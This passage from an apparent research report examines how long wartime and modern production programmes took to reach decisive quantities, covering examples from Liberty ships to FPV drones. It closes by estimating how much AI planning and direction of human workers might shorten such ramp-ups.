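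A flaw of this kind could stay hidden for years. The wartime tanker *Capitan* broke in two one night in December 1948, after the air temperature had fallen from 69°F to about 35°F in twelve hours. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, traced the break to a small crack near the deck edge. The ship had probably bumped a post or pier long before, cracking the brittle metal beside two welds. The two halves stayed afloat, and a yard repaired the ship.

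Shipyards replaced the square hatch corners with rounded, reinforced ones and supervised welding more closely. They also installed crack arresters, long slots in the plating covered by riveted straps, to stop cracks from spreading past the slots. According to Sinclair, about 1,000 finished Liberties received these arresters. Serious fractures peaked at 20 in January 1944, and no month of the following winter had as many, even though the yards had delivered hundreds more ships. This suggests that the fixes worked, though changes in weather, routes and how crews loaded ballast may also have helped.

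Officials recognised by the end of 1942 that Liberty ships were cracking, but researchers looking for the cause did not reproduce the cracking in a laboratory until some time in 1944. By the start of that year, the yards had delivered about two-thirds of all the Liberty ships they would build.

### Whether haste or poor steel was to blame

Thompson's 2001 article on the Liberty yards found that they achieved part of their productivity gain by sacrificing quality, because ships built faster were more likely to fracture. Other evidence also suggests haste. According to UNC Charlotte, the inquiry attributed 25% of the fractures to faulty workmanship and another 20% to a combination of workmanship and design. Bourneuf traces many bearing problems to poor alignment of the engines during installation, at a time when the yards put setting delivery records ahead of avoiding later repairs.

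An official of the American Bureau of Shipping told Truman's committee that there were too few qualified independent inspectors. The New York Journal-American reported him as saying that the reliability of the steel therefore depended almost wholly on the integrity of its makers.

But the remaining 55% of the fractures came from design faults that even perfect workmanship would have done little to prevent. Cracks also appeared in ships from every yard, and often ran through sound plates and away from the welds. The steel had passed the standard tests. In a 1949 letter issued with Williams and Meyerson's report, the official Ship Structure Committee wrote that when the *Capitan*'s steel was bought, nobody recognised notch sensitivity as important to its quality. British-built welded ships cracked less often, which Sinclair attributes to steel with more manganese relative to its carbon.

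Comparisons between yards can also mislead. The Bethlehem-Fairfield yard in Baltimore riveted part of each hull and had far fewer cracks, but at its best it also used more labour per ship than the Richmond and Oregon yards. Anyone who ignored the difference in labour could mistake the effect of rivets for the effect of working slowly.

Haste seems to have caused a large minority of the cracks directly, and it is the main reason the design and steel faults spread to so many ships. A slower programme would probably have bought the same steel and copied the same square hatch corners, but it would have had only a few dozen welded ships at sea in the first cold winter, instead of hundreds.

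### B-29s that could not fly

The Army ordered more than 1,600 B-29 bombers before the first one flew in September 1942. The aircraft's new Wright engines overheated and caught fire, and their magnesium crankcases burned fiercely. On 18 February 1943 an engine fire brought down the second prototype in Seattle, killing all 11 people on board and about 20 on the ground. Production continued while engineers worked on the engine. *The Production Record* describes the B-29 as a hastily produced aircraft that "in a very real sense had its service testing in combat".

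By the start of 1944, factories had delivered 97 B-29s, but only 16 could fly. Most of the rest were waiting at modification centres for changes and missing equipment. On 9 March General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, went to Kansas to see the first bombers leave for Asia and found that none was ready. The Army sent mechanics and specialists from across the country, and Boeing took about 600 workers off its Wichita assembly line. They replaced engines, rewired electrical connections and fitted equipment, often outdoors in the snow. By mid-April they had about 150 bombers ready.

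The engines remained unreliable. Five of the bombers crashed near Karachi that April, mostly because of overheating. On the first raid, against Bangkok on 5 June, 98 bombers took off and five were lost, none of them to enemy fire.

Rushing did get the B-29 accepted in quantity sooner. The Army accepted its 500th plane 22 months after the first flight, compared with 30 months for the much simpler B-24. But the early raids, flown from India and China, achieved little, and the main bombing of Japan, from the Mariana Islands, did not begin until that November. The experience gained by the first crews and mechanics probably helped the later campaign more than the raids themselves did.

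The number of finished aircraft had been misleading before. In 1939 Arnold spent his available money on complete aircraft and expected more funds for spare parts to follow, but these took more than a year to arrive. In May 1941 one fighter group had 30% of its aircraft grounded for lack of parts. By that summer the Air Corps was taking parts from about a fifth of its new aircraft to keep others flying. Manufacturers also had an incentive to neglect spares, because they were judged on their deliveries of whole aircraft.

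### Submarine sections and falsified engine tests

The German navy began mass-producing the Type XXI submarine without building a prototype, and the boats entered combat too late to matter. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wanted inland steel firms to make the hull in eight sections, which shipyards would then join. Many of the firms had never built ships. Their sections often did not match, and the yards had to correct them before welding them together. The yard in Danzig launched the first boat on 19 April 1944, in time for Hitler's birthday, with wooden plugs in some of its unfinished openings. The navy commissioned about 118 boats, but only about four were ready for combat when Germany surrendered. Bombing and crew training also caused delay. The Liberty yards made most of their sections on site, so a welder who found a bad joint could report it to a nearby shop.

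At Lockland, Ohio, false records hid faults in the engines that a Curtiss-Wright subsidiary was making for medium bombers. Truman's committee reported in July 1943 that the plant had falsified tests, forged inspection reports and let production managers overrule inspectors. More than a quarter of its engines had consistently failed in at least one major part during a three-hour test run. The Army's inspectors had been too close to the company, and those who objected risked a transfer. The company denied the charges, but in 1944 courts martial convicted three Army officers of neglect of duty. False records delay the correction of flaws, so even a small flaw can spread through months of output.

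### The Baltimore vaccine plant

In 2020 the American government reserved space for making Covid-19 vaccines at a plant in Baltimore run by Emergent BioSolutions. The plant had little experience of production on that scale, but it was soon making both the Johnson & Johnson and the AstraZeneca vaccines. In early 2021 material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, ruining enough for up to 15 million doses. Johnson & Johnson found the contamination in testing before anyone received a dose from the batch.

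The losses then grew far beyond that batch. In April, government inspectors found poorly trained staff and dirty conditions, and production stopped until July. In June, regulators released about 10 million doses' worth but rejected about 60 million. Congressional investigators later put the total lost to the plant's quality problems at nearly 400 million doses. Many of these may have been harmless, but the company could not prove it. Poor controls can therefore make a factory discard good units along with bad ones. The United States had two other vaccines by then, so the effect was probably worse for countries waiting for American exports.

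### When shipping flawed units is still right

A maker should generally ship a flawed unit if the expected harm from its failures is smaller than the harm of waiting for a fix. By this test, the Liberty yards were right to keep working. The eight wartime ships lost to fractures, not all of them Liberties, equalled a little over two days of Liberty deliveries in 1943. A one-month halt would have meant about 108 fewer ships. This comparison leaves out the 26 deaths and the time cracked ships spent under repair, but neither would have justified a long halt during a shipping shortage. Executives told Truman's committee much the same, the San Francisco News reported, calling the Liberties excellent emergency ships although 20 of the 182 from the Bay Area then in service had cracked, half of them seriously.

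In the hypothetical missile campaign against 40 air bases, the attacker needs 270 missiles if 80% of them work, and the factory makes that many by month 10. If a flaw cuts reliability to 60%, the attacker needs 354 missiles, which the factory reaches in month 12. Accepting the flaw is therefore quicker if correcting it would delay production by more than two months. The Navy accepted duds among its proximity fuzes for similar reasons.

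This calculation works only if units fail independently. If one bad component makes every missile fail in cold weather, an attack on a cold day will fail, however many missiles the country has. Liberty ships shared a flaw too, but they sailed at different times and in different weather, so the cracks appeared gradually and engineers had time to respond. Weapons stockpiled for a single surprise attack would give no such warning, which makes realistic testing beforehand far more valuable.

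## How long the gap has been across cases

The table below lists the main programmes described so far alongside several others. For a new device, the gap runs from the first working prototype to a threshold quantity. For a programme that scaled up an existing kind of product, marked with an asterisk, the gap starts when demand jumped. Only some of the thresholds were decisive. The others are round numbers or large deployments that provide an end date. Accounts differ slightly on some of the dates.

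| Case | Working prototype (* = jump in demand) | First production unit | First use | Threshold | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane and Spitfire fighters | November 1935 | October 1937 | 1939 | 47 squadrons of modern fighters, July 1940 | 56 |
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1945 | August 1945 | 123 bombs, February to August 1949 | 43–49 |
| Penicillin | February 1941 | 1942 | 1943, army trials | 2.3 million doses for Normandy, June 1944 | 40 |
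| A-26 bomber | July 1942 | September 1943 | 1944 | Six groups overseas, May 1945 | 34 |
| Me 262 jet fighter | July 1942 | Spring 1944 | July 1944 | 37 in one attack, March 1945 | 32 |
| B-24 bomber | December 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 500 accepted, mid-1942 | 30 |
| Proximity fuze | September 1941 | September 1942 | January 1943 | At least 1.3 million made, December 1943 | 27 |
| V-2 missile | October 1942 | About January 1944 | September 1944 | 600 a month, September 1944 | 23 |
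| B-29 bomber | September 1942 | 1943 | June 1944 | 500 accepted, July 1944 | 22 |
| mRNA vaccines | November 2020 | 2020, during trials | December 2020 | Half of American adults fully vaccinated, May 2021 | 6 |
| American 155 mm shells* | February 2022 | – | – | 100,000 a month, not reached by mid-2025 | More than 40 |
| Ukrainian first-person-view drones* | Mid-2022 | 2022 | 2022 | One million in a year, 2024 | About 30 |
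| American synthetic rubber* | December 1941 | April 1942 | 1942 | A year's output above 1940 rubber consumption, 1944 | 24–36 |
| Liberty ships* | January 1941 | December 1941 | 1942 | 544 delivered, December 1942 | 23 |

Seven of the ten new devices took between 22 and 40 months to go from first working prototype to decisive quantity. The V-2 and the Me 262 never became decisive, so their figures measure only the time to a large deployment. First use usually came sooner, after 16 to 24 months for the fuze, the B-29, the V-2 and the Me 262.

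### Penicillin, rubber, vaccines, drones and shells

Penicillin's gap was 40 months, most of it spent finding a production process good enough to replicate. The drug cured infected mice in May 1940, and doctors in Oxford gave it to a dying policeman in February 1941. He improved for several days, then died after the supply ran out. The Oxford group grew its mould in shallow vessels, which took up a lot of space and produced very little drug. A government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, raised the yield by feeding the mould corn steep liquor, a by-product of starch-making, and by finding a better strain on a melon. Drug companies then learned to grow the mould in deep, aerated tanks. American output rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to nearly 1.7 trillion in 1944, roughly an 80-fold increase.

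American production of synthetic rubber of all types rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 750,000 tons in 1944. The product was already known, as German firms had made a similar rubber in the 1930s. In early 1942, Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off about 90% of America's natural rubber supply. Companies pooled their patents, and the government paid for the plants. The hardest part was making enough butadiene, one of the two main ingredients. Planners had expected to make most of it from petroleum, but plants that used alcohol started sooner and supplied most of it in 1943.

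The gap for mRNA vaccines is six months if counted from the trial results of November 2020, which first showed that a vaccine of this kind protected people, and 15 months if counted from February 2020, when Moderna finished its first batch for human trials. Governments had ordered hundreds of millions of doses before the results, and the makers built up production during the trials. Even so, Pfizer halved its 2020 target from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because of trouble with raw materials. With BioNTech, it made about three billion doses in 2021.

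A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles. Ukrainian volunteers began arming hobby models in 2022, using mostly Chinese parts. In December 2023 President Zelensky set a target of one million for the following year, and manufacturers exceeded it. The defence ministry then planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Reported deliveries were closer to three million, still more than double the previous year's. Denain and Rivière put FPV output more cautiously at over two million a year, and note that production began in artisan workshops rather than traditional factories.

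Shells for 155 mm guns, the standard Western heavy artillery, were a much older product, and their makers have done worse against their targets. American factories made about 14,000 a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The US Army aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025. In mid-2025 output was about 40,000 a month, and the Army had moved the target to 2026. The European Union promised Ukraine a million shells in the year to March 2024 and delivered about half on time. It later aimed for the capacity to make two million a year by the end of 2025, but a factory's stated capacity can be well above what it makes.

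A shell needs an explosive filling and a propellant charge as well as a metal body. In 1941, Churchill told the Commons that British factories had made several million shells and components that were still waiting to be filled (UK Parliament, *Production*, 1941). The new filling factories were in remote districts and had not yet reached full capacity.

### How much a jump in demand speeds up growth

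Denain and Rivière, writing for the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, compared how fast output grew before and after six such jumps in demand. A multiplier of 1.25 means each year's output was 1.25 times the previous year's. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | After | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
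| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that such shocks speed up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases". This range compares the two multipliers and is not the increase in output itself. It leaves out two of the six rows, rubber (far above the range) and drones (below it).

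The drone row looks wrong, or at least mislabelled. If output of FPV drones had grown 1.32 times a year, as the row has it, and reached two million in 2025, it would have been about 870,000 in 2022, when volunteers were only starting to arm them. Even if workshops had made 100,000 that year, which is surely too many, output would have had to grow 2.7 times a year to reach two million by 2025. Elsewhere in the same report, world production of all drones doubles every 33 months, or grows 1.29 times a year. Because that rate is so close to 1.32, the row probably includes camera drones and other civilian models, whose sales had little to do with the war.

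With a growth rate of 2.7, the drone case would move from below the range to slightly above it. The top of the range would then be too low for two of the six cases, both of them products made on a small scale before the shock. The growth rate in the shell row may instead be too high. American output grew only about 1.4-fold a year from early 2022 to mid-2025, so a combined figure of 1.7 means either that European output grew much faster or that the figure includes some planned capacity.

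The time needed to reach a decisive quantity depends on the starting output as well as the growth rate. A hundredfold increase takes three years at the rubber rate, four and a half at the fighter rate and almost nine at the shell rate. The shell makers needed only a sevenfold increase to meet the American target. With output multiplying by 1.7 each year, that would take a little under four years, slightly longer than the Army had allowed.

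### Churchill's four years

In *The Gathering Storm* (1948; Distributed Proofreaders Canada e-book, 2019), Churchill wrote that munitions production on a national scale takes four years. The first year yields nothing and the second very little, but the third yields "a lot" and the fourth "a flood". He used the rule to argue that the year after the Munich agreement of 1938 had helped Germany more than Britain, because German industry was already in its third or fourth year of intense preparation.

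British aircraft production in the First World War followed the pattern fairly well. StrategyPage's *British Munitions Production During the Great War, 1914-1918* gives output, evidently in thousands, as 1.9 in 1915, 6.1 in 1916, 14.7 in 1917 and 32 in 1918. Output in the first three years was 6%, 19% and 46% of the fourth year's. American munitions production in the Second World War also fits if the count starts in the summer of 1940, when Congress voted the money for a large expansion. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* dates the peak to late 1943 and early 1944, which was the fourth year. Counted from Pearl Harbor, the peak came after only about two years.

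Britain's plans are harder to fit to this pattern. According to *From Pearl Harbor to Victory in Europe*, the programmes of 1939 to 1941 assumed that the armed forces would reach their planned strength soon after the end of 1941. That was less than two and a half years after war broke out, but about six years after Britain adopted its first rearmament programme. German munitions output kept rising until the middle of 1944, long after the fourth year, whichever starting date is used.

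Poor planning could also explain a four-year delay. In the United States, officials gave so many contracts the top priority rating that the rating no longer guaranteed materials. Many historians credit the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed metals, with solving this problem. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) disputes this because the plan became compulsory only in July 1943, when the country was already beginning to cut munitions production. It suggests that the delay may simply have been the time needed to build factories and fill them with work in progress, and that the market did much of the coordinating.

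Their timing argument counts strongly against the claim that one plan rescued the programme, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could have shortened the delay, since better priorities in 1941 might still have helped. Churchill's rule best describes a whole economy moving from peace to war. A single product can ramp up faster when it draws on an industry that has already expanded, as the B-29 did.

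### Aircraft designed after Pearl Harbor

The other old rule is that almost no American aircraft that fought in large numbers was designed after Pearl Harbor. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, an official history, says that every aircraft the Army fought with was in production or under development before 7 December 1941. The time from conception to tactical use was rarely less than three years and often five or more.

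Among the main bombers, the A-26 comes closest to an exception. Douglas began designing it in January 1941 and first flew it in July 1942, but the Army had accepted only 21 by the start of March 1944. General Arnold complained that he wanted it "for use in this war and not for the next war". The Navy's Hellcat fighter also fits the rule, because Grumman received the contract in June 1941. Lockheed designed the P-80 jet fighter in 1943, and a few reached Europe before the war ended, but none fought there.

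The rule is true, but partly because the United States was at war for only 44 months. If a new aircraft takes three to five years, very few designs begun after the first day could arrive in time, and more would have in a longer war. Aircraft would also take years in peacetime. Churchill told the UK Parliament that an aeroplane then took five or six years from conception to completion. Britain shortened this in wartime by ordering large numbers from drawings or after a single pilot model, and accepted that some types would fail.

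Changing an existing aircraft was much quicker. In the spring of 1942 the Army decided to turn the P-51 fighter into a dive bomber, and by early 1943 it had equipped two groups with the new version. The P-51 also became a far better aircraft after engineers fitted a Merlin engine in late 1942. Simple weapons were quicker too. The bazooka, a shoulder-fired anti-tank rocket launcher, was first demonstrated in the spring of 1942 and reached North Africa that November. The rule therefore applies to complex machines with new airframes and is of little use for upgrades or simple devices.

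### What made some gaps shorter

Complexity alone doesn't explain the order of the table. Of the three American bombers, the B-29 was the most complex but had the shortest gap. The Army had ordered it in bulk before it flew. Complexity seems to matter more when comparing very different products, such as a hobby drone and a bomber.

When production was ordered early, part of the wait came before the prototype worked, most of all for the atomic bomb. The gap for the A-26 grows from 34 months to 52 if it is measured from the start of design instead of the first flight. A short gap in the table can therefore follow a long and expensive programme that might have produced nothing usable. Governments that ordered vaccines in advance knowingly took that risk.

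Foreign orders gave the American aircraft industry a head start. By 1940 Britain and France had paid for $72 million worth of new American plant, which by one estimate brought the expansion forward by a year. Roosevelt's programme therefore started with more factories and a larger workforce than the American armed forces had paid for.

The Liberty yards and the drone workshops benefited most from an existing industry. Anyone assembling an FPV drone could buy motors, cameras and radio links from firms that already made them for hobbyists. Penicillin makers had to develop a new way of growing mould, and engine problems delayed the Me 262. Germany was short of the nickel and other metals that jet engines need to withstand heat, so Junkers redesigned the engine to use less of them. The airframe had flown under jet power in July 1942, but Junkers did not produce engines in quantity until 1944.

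Substitute materials could also fail. When aluminium ran short, the American army air forces tried to develop aircraft built mostly of steel and wood. *The Production Record* calls these experiments disappointing and lists five types. In rubber production, by contrast, alcohol was a good substitute for petroleum in the early plants. Changing the raw material for rubber was probably easier than redesigning an aircraft around different materials, because the finished rubber was the same.

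Many parallel sites allow faster growth if each can make the whole product or a self-contained part of it. Drone production spread across many small firms, so one firm's trouble held up only its own share. American shells passed through a few specialised plants, and for most of the period since 2022 one plant in Iowa filled nearly all of them with explosive. Aircraft were between the two. Subcontractors made about 30% of American airframe weight during the war, but some manufacturers doubted they were worth the trouble. One survey found that subcontractors helped most when they made large sections rather than small parts, presumably because the main factory then had fewer deliveries to coordinate.

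A crisis can also raise output only temporarily. Churchill told Parliament that in the three months after Dunkirk in 1940, British workers rushed every half-finished weapon to completion, often at the expense of output soon afterwards. He called the resulting figures abnormally inflated. A ramp-up rate measured from those months would have overestimated output in the months that followed.

These comparisons rest on 14 cases and at least five overlapping causes, so they can't show how many months each cause accounted for. The evidence is best for early orders, because the B-24 and the B-29 came from the same industry and the same war. But the B-29 also benefited from factories and suppliers that did not exist when the B-24 first flew.

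### Ramp-ups that left few records

The table probably makes production gaps look shorter than they usually are, because it includes only weapons that reached a threshold quantity. Weapons that stalled in the factory are left out. They also tend to be less well documented, since they often have no proud contractor, no veterans who used them and no historians interested in their dates.

If the Army had scrapped the B-26 bomber in 1942, few people would now count it as a production programme. The Army ordered it from drawings in 1939, and the first one flew in November 1940. Accidents were so common that crews called it the "Widow Maker". In 1942 the Army suspended production until Martin had made changes, including a larger wing, and it seriously considered scrapping the aircraft twice more that year. After intensive pilot training the B-26 did well, and the Army eventually accepted 5,157.

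The American aircraft programme of the First World War reached large-scale production too late. The country had 55 aircraft when the fighting began, 51 of them obsolete. By the end of November 1918, after the armistice on the 11th, it had built 3,227 bombers of a single type and shipped slightly more than half of them abroad, according to *Production Goes to War*. The programme succeeded by number built, but many of the aircraft can have seen little or no combat.

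Success also changes how people remember a programme. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* argues that sentimental myths about American production now make its lessons harder to understand. The myths tend to date the start of mobilization too late, for instance to Pearl Harbor, and so leave out the 18 months or more of orders and factory-building that came before.

Some bias instead overstates the gap. Products that scale up without trouble attract little attention, and much less has been written about the bazooka than about Willow Run. Several programmes also moved slowly because nobody was in a hurry. The atomic stockpile barely grew in 1946 and 1947, and Britain was at peace for most of the Hurricane's 56 months. A more determined effort from the start would have shortened both gaps.

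The cases aren't independent either. Nine of the fourteen reached their thresholds between 1942 and 1945, most of them in the United States, where they competed for the same machine tools, metals and engineers. A single product with first claim on those resources might have gone faster. The three most recent cases provide little evidence that ramp-ups have generally become faster since then. Vaccines were the fastest in the table, drones took about as long as a wartime bomber, and shells, the oldest and simplest of the three, have been the slowest.

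## What AI could shorten while people and existing factories do the work

An advanced AI system that set out to mass-produce a new device would at first depend on human workers and existing factories. It might design, plan and diagnose problems much faster than people, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set. The time it could save depends on how much of the ramp-up is spent thinking rather than waiting for physical processes.

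| Stage | Thinking | Physical waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Producible design | Drawings, tolerances, choice of materials | Building and testing revised prototypes |
| Plant | Layout, permit applications, orders | Construction, curing of concrete, power connections |
| Tooling | Design of jigs and dies, process plans, machining programs | Delivery of machine tools, cutting of dies, trial parts |
| Components | Choice of suppliers, redesign around shortages | Suppliers' own ramp-ups, transport |
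| Rate production | Schedules, work instructions, fault-finding | Machining, assembly, endurance tests, workers' practice |
| Acceptance and delivery | Test plans, training courses | Test firings, shipping, hands-on training |

How much time AI could save depends on how much of a programme's delay comes from thinking rather than physical work. Faster thinking would have helped a great deal at Willow Run, where Ford's engineers spent much of the delay redrawing the bomber and designing tools. It would have helped less with the atomic stockpile in 1947, when getting more plutonium meant building new reactors. Fault-finding involves both kinds of work. An AI system might analyse the results of a 1,000-hour engine test in seconds, but the engine would still have to run for six weeks.

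### How much time would remain

Suppose a ramp-up lasts T months, a fraction f of that time is thinking, and AI does the thinking s times faster. If nothing else changes, the time left is

T × (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up 40% of a 24-month ramp-up, doing it ten times faster shortens the ramp-up to 24 × (0.6 + 0.04), or about 15 months. The table shows the ramp-up time under other assumptions.

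| Share that is thinking | Thinking twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.6 | 19.7 | 19.2 |
| 40% | 19.2 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| 70% | 15.6 | 8.9 | 7.2 |

If thinking takes 40% of the time, making it instant rather than ten times as fast saves only one more month. Assuming a share of 70% instead of 40% adds more than six months to the saving. These shares are assumptions, and engineers' timesheets wouldn't be enough to determine them, because only work that holds up the finishing date counts. The Alabama firm that faced a 15-month wait for a grinder in 1952 would have gained nothing by finishing its drawings early, unless that had let it order the grinder sooner.

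The formula also assumes that better thinking does not shorten the waiting, which is probably too pessimistic. Ford scrapped nearly half of its jigs and fixtures for the B-24, partly because of errors in the drawings. If the 24-month ramp-up includes four months spent remaking tools and AI prevents half of that, the estimate falls from about 15 months to 13. An AI system might also redesign a product to avoid a scarce component, or order items with long lead times earlier because it could predict the final design better.

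In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) applies a similar formula to computer chips, adding a term for the work of checking and approving changes. In his central scenario, design becomes four times faster and verification twice as fast, but fabrication speeds up by only 3%. The whole project, up to a tested and qualified chip, then takes 32% less time. Wang stresses that all these inputs are hypothetical.

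Wang also gives an example of a speed-up that did not carry over to the whole factory. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys reported computing the patterns for printing chips 40 to 60 times faster in certain workflows. Processing a wafer took about 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips, according to an industry account from 2021. Wang thinks the largest saving may come from avoiding failed designs, since each one sends the project back through the factory. In a 2024 industry survey, only 14% of chip projects reported success with their first silicon. But AI can also produce more candidate designs than engineers and test equipment can check, which lengthens the queue for testing.

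### What AI has done in factories so far

Few published studies measure AI's effect on tool design, commissioning or ramp-up. Most results cover a single task, and none of those below covers a whole ramp-up.

Some of the clearest tests of AI planning are in machining. *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (Karvonen, April 2025) reports that most leading models misread the shape of a simple brass part when asked to plan its machining. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the features in about one attempt in four, but it usually proposed clamping the part in a fixture that covered the spot to be drilled. *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, by a mechanical engineer who signs himself Andy, reports later tests of models including Claude Opus 4.6 on two lathe parts. The models sometimes planned the simpler part correctly, but none of their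 plans for the harder one would have worked from start to finish.

*MillBill* (2026) tested newer models on 100 parts and scored their machining programs by simulating the cuts. An agent built on GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that brought an average of 94.3% of each part's surface to within 0.1 mm of the design, compared with 83.0% for an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5. The paper's own system, also called MillBill, combines a smaller language model with conventional geometry software. It reached 97.4% and took about 16 minutes a part. It reached 97.0% without the language model, so nearly all of its accuracy came from the conventional software.

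These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier tests, but they suggest rapid progress in writing machining programs. They don't show how many finished parts would be usable, because a part with 97% of its surface correct may still be scrap. The simulation also left out clamping, vibration, tool wear and the bending of tools under load. Clamping and vibration were among the problems Gemini handled badly in Karvonen's test.

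*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) provides some evidence on planning too. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the paper's 360 abstract planning problems, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. Factory scheduling is harder in one respect, because the planner must first find out which machines are working and which parts have arrived.

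Results from working plants are smaller. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot in a motor factory that cut the time for one production stage from about 319 seconds to between 160 and 176, raising the stage's potential output by 81% to 99%. But each motor took 53 minutes to make in all, so the estimated gain for the whole process was only about 5%. The estimate is based on stages running one after another. If they ran at the same time, the gain could be much larger if this stage was the slowest, or zero if it wasn't.

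*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reports that inspection time on an active assembly line fell from 82 to 61 seconds a unit. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) cites an automated quality system in the car industry that cut production costs by 52% and inspection costs by 78%. That is a single case, and it measures cost rather than the time needed to reach full output. Wang cites gains of 3% to 5% in equipment throughput from selected uses of AI in chip factories.

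There is even less evidence on whether AI could shorten commissioning, the work of getting newly installed equipment to run properly. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) found no earlier study of AI agents across the main tasks of robot programming, such as writing new components, adapting old ones and finding defects. It notes that researchers had tried one related system only on a small test bed.

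### Forethought's tenfold estimate

A much larger gain might come from AI directing human workers. It might watch each worker through a phone's camera and microphone, give advice in real time and coordinate whole projects. *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note by Davidson and Hadshar (2025) for Forethought, suggests that this could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replace the workers. The estimate is the product of three factors.

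| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 |
| More manual workers | About 2 |
| Total | 12, which they round to about 10 |

They call the note rough and say they are uncertain about the size of each gain.

The factor for workers comes from differences between people in similar jobs. In two studies, mostly of manual work, a worker three standard deviations above the mean produced 1.6 or 1.9 times the average. If performance follows a normal distribution, only about one worker in 740 is that good. Doubling output this way would require raising almost everyone to that level or higher. AI could teach a better method, but it couldn't pass on strength, stamina or a steady hand, and a worker on a moving line can't go faster than the line. Raising everyone by one standard deviation would multiply output by about 1.2. Davidson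 and Hadshar reply that AI direction might make workers better than today's best, which is possible if nobody has yet found the best method.

The factor for firms is the largest and the least certain. Studies imply that a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as a firm at the mean. Some of that difference comes from things that advice can't supply, such as newer machines, a better location or a popular brand. Where researchers measure productivity by sales, a firm that charges higher prices also looks more productive. Some firms are near the top only because they had a good year. Well-run firms may also attract better workers, in which case multiplying the factor for firms by the factor for workers counts part of that advantage twice.

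Averaging across firms without weighting by size can also overstate the gain from raising every firm to the best firm's level. Suppose one firm makes 3 units per worker and nine others each make 0.78 per worker. The average across firms is 1, which implies a threefold gain. But if the best firm already employs 40% of the workers, the industry makes 1.67 units per worker, and the gain is 1.8-fold.

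Wartime evidence suggests that better organisation can raise output a lot. Boeing's Seattle plant reached almost five times the output it was equipped for, mostly through better coordination. But Boeing was still early in learning to mass-produce a bomber. A factory that has made the same product for twenty years probably has less to gain.

The last factor assumes that office workers move to manual jobs once AI does their old ones. If half of all workers already do manual work, doubling their number would require everyone else to join them. The new workers could share existing machines by working extra shifts, except in plants such as steelworks that already run around the clock. The workforce for a single urgent product can grow much more. The American aircraft workforce grew perhaps sixteenfold in four years because workers could move from other industries.

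More cautious values of 1.2 for workers, 1.7 for firms and 1.2 for extra hands multiply to about 2.4. The factory tabulated at the start, with a planned rate of 100 units a month, makes its 5,000th unit in month 59. Making even 2.4 times as many units every month would bring that forward to month 29, and making ten times as many would bring it forward to month 13. The factory would also need proportionately more materials and components each month, which better management doesn't provide.

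### Epoch AI's baseline for robots

In their study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion of robot production. Their figures therefore provide a baseline for considering what AI direction might add.

A new robot factory would take an estimated 6 to 9 months to build in China if money were not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but a firm can convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. Concrete takes as long to set in China as in the West, so most of the difference must come from permits, contracts, the supply of builders and the distance to suppliers. AI could prepare the permit applications and coordinate the contractors, but shortening a legal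 review period would still require a government decision.

Components also limit production. Denain and Rivière find that high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small fast motor move a heavy limb, would run out first. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers each year. A humanoid robot in their model needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so the supply of each type is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 30 times the 2025 output, and it assumes that no other industry uses these gears. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more.

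The limit on reducer production can rise, since making reducers requires precise machining but no clean rooms. One forecast is that output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, with a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand surges. Better design could also help. Better control software has already let robots with simple grippers do precise work, which reduces the need for complicated hands.

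The ranges below are yearly production rates at the end of 2030, if demand jumps at the end of 2027.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | About 20 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

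The estimate of factory space for humanoids is weakly supported because it rests mainly on one American plant, Agility's RoboFab, which makes 150 to 500 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume it could make 6,000 a year, or 60% of its target. They point out that this would match a car factory's output per square foot, but RoboFab would have to increase its production at least twelvefold to confirm the assumption.

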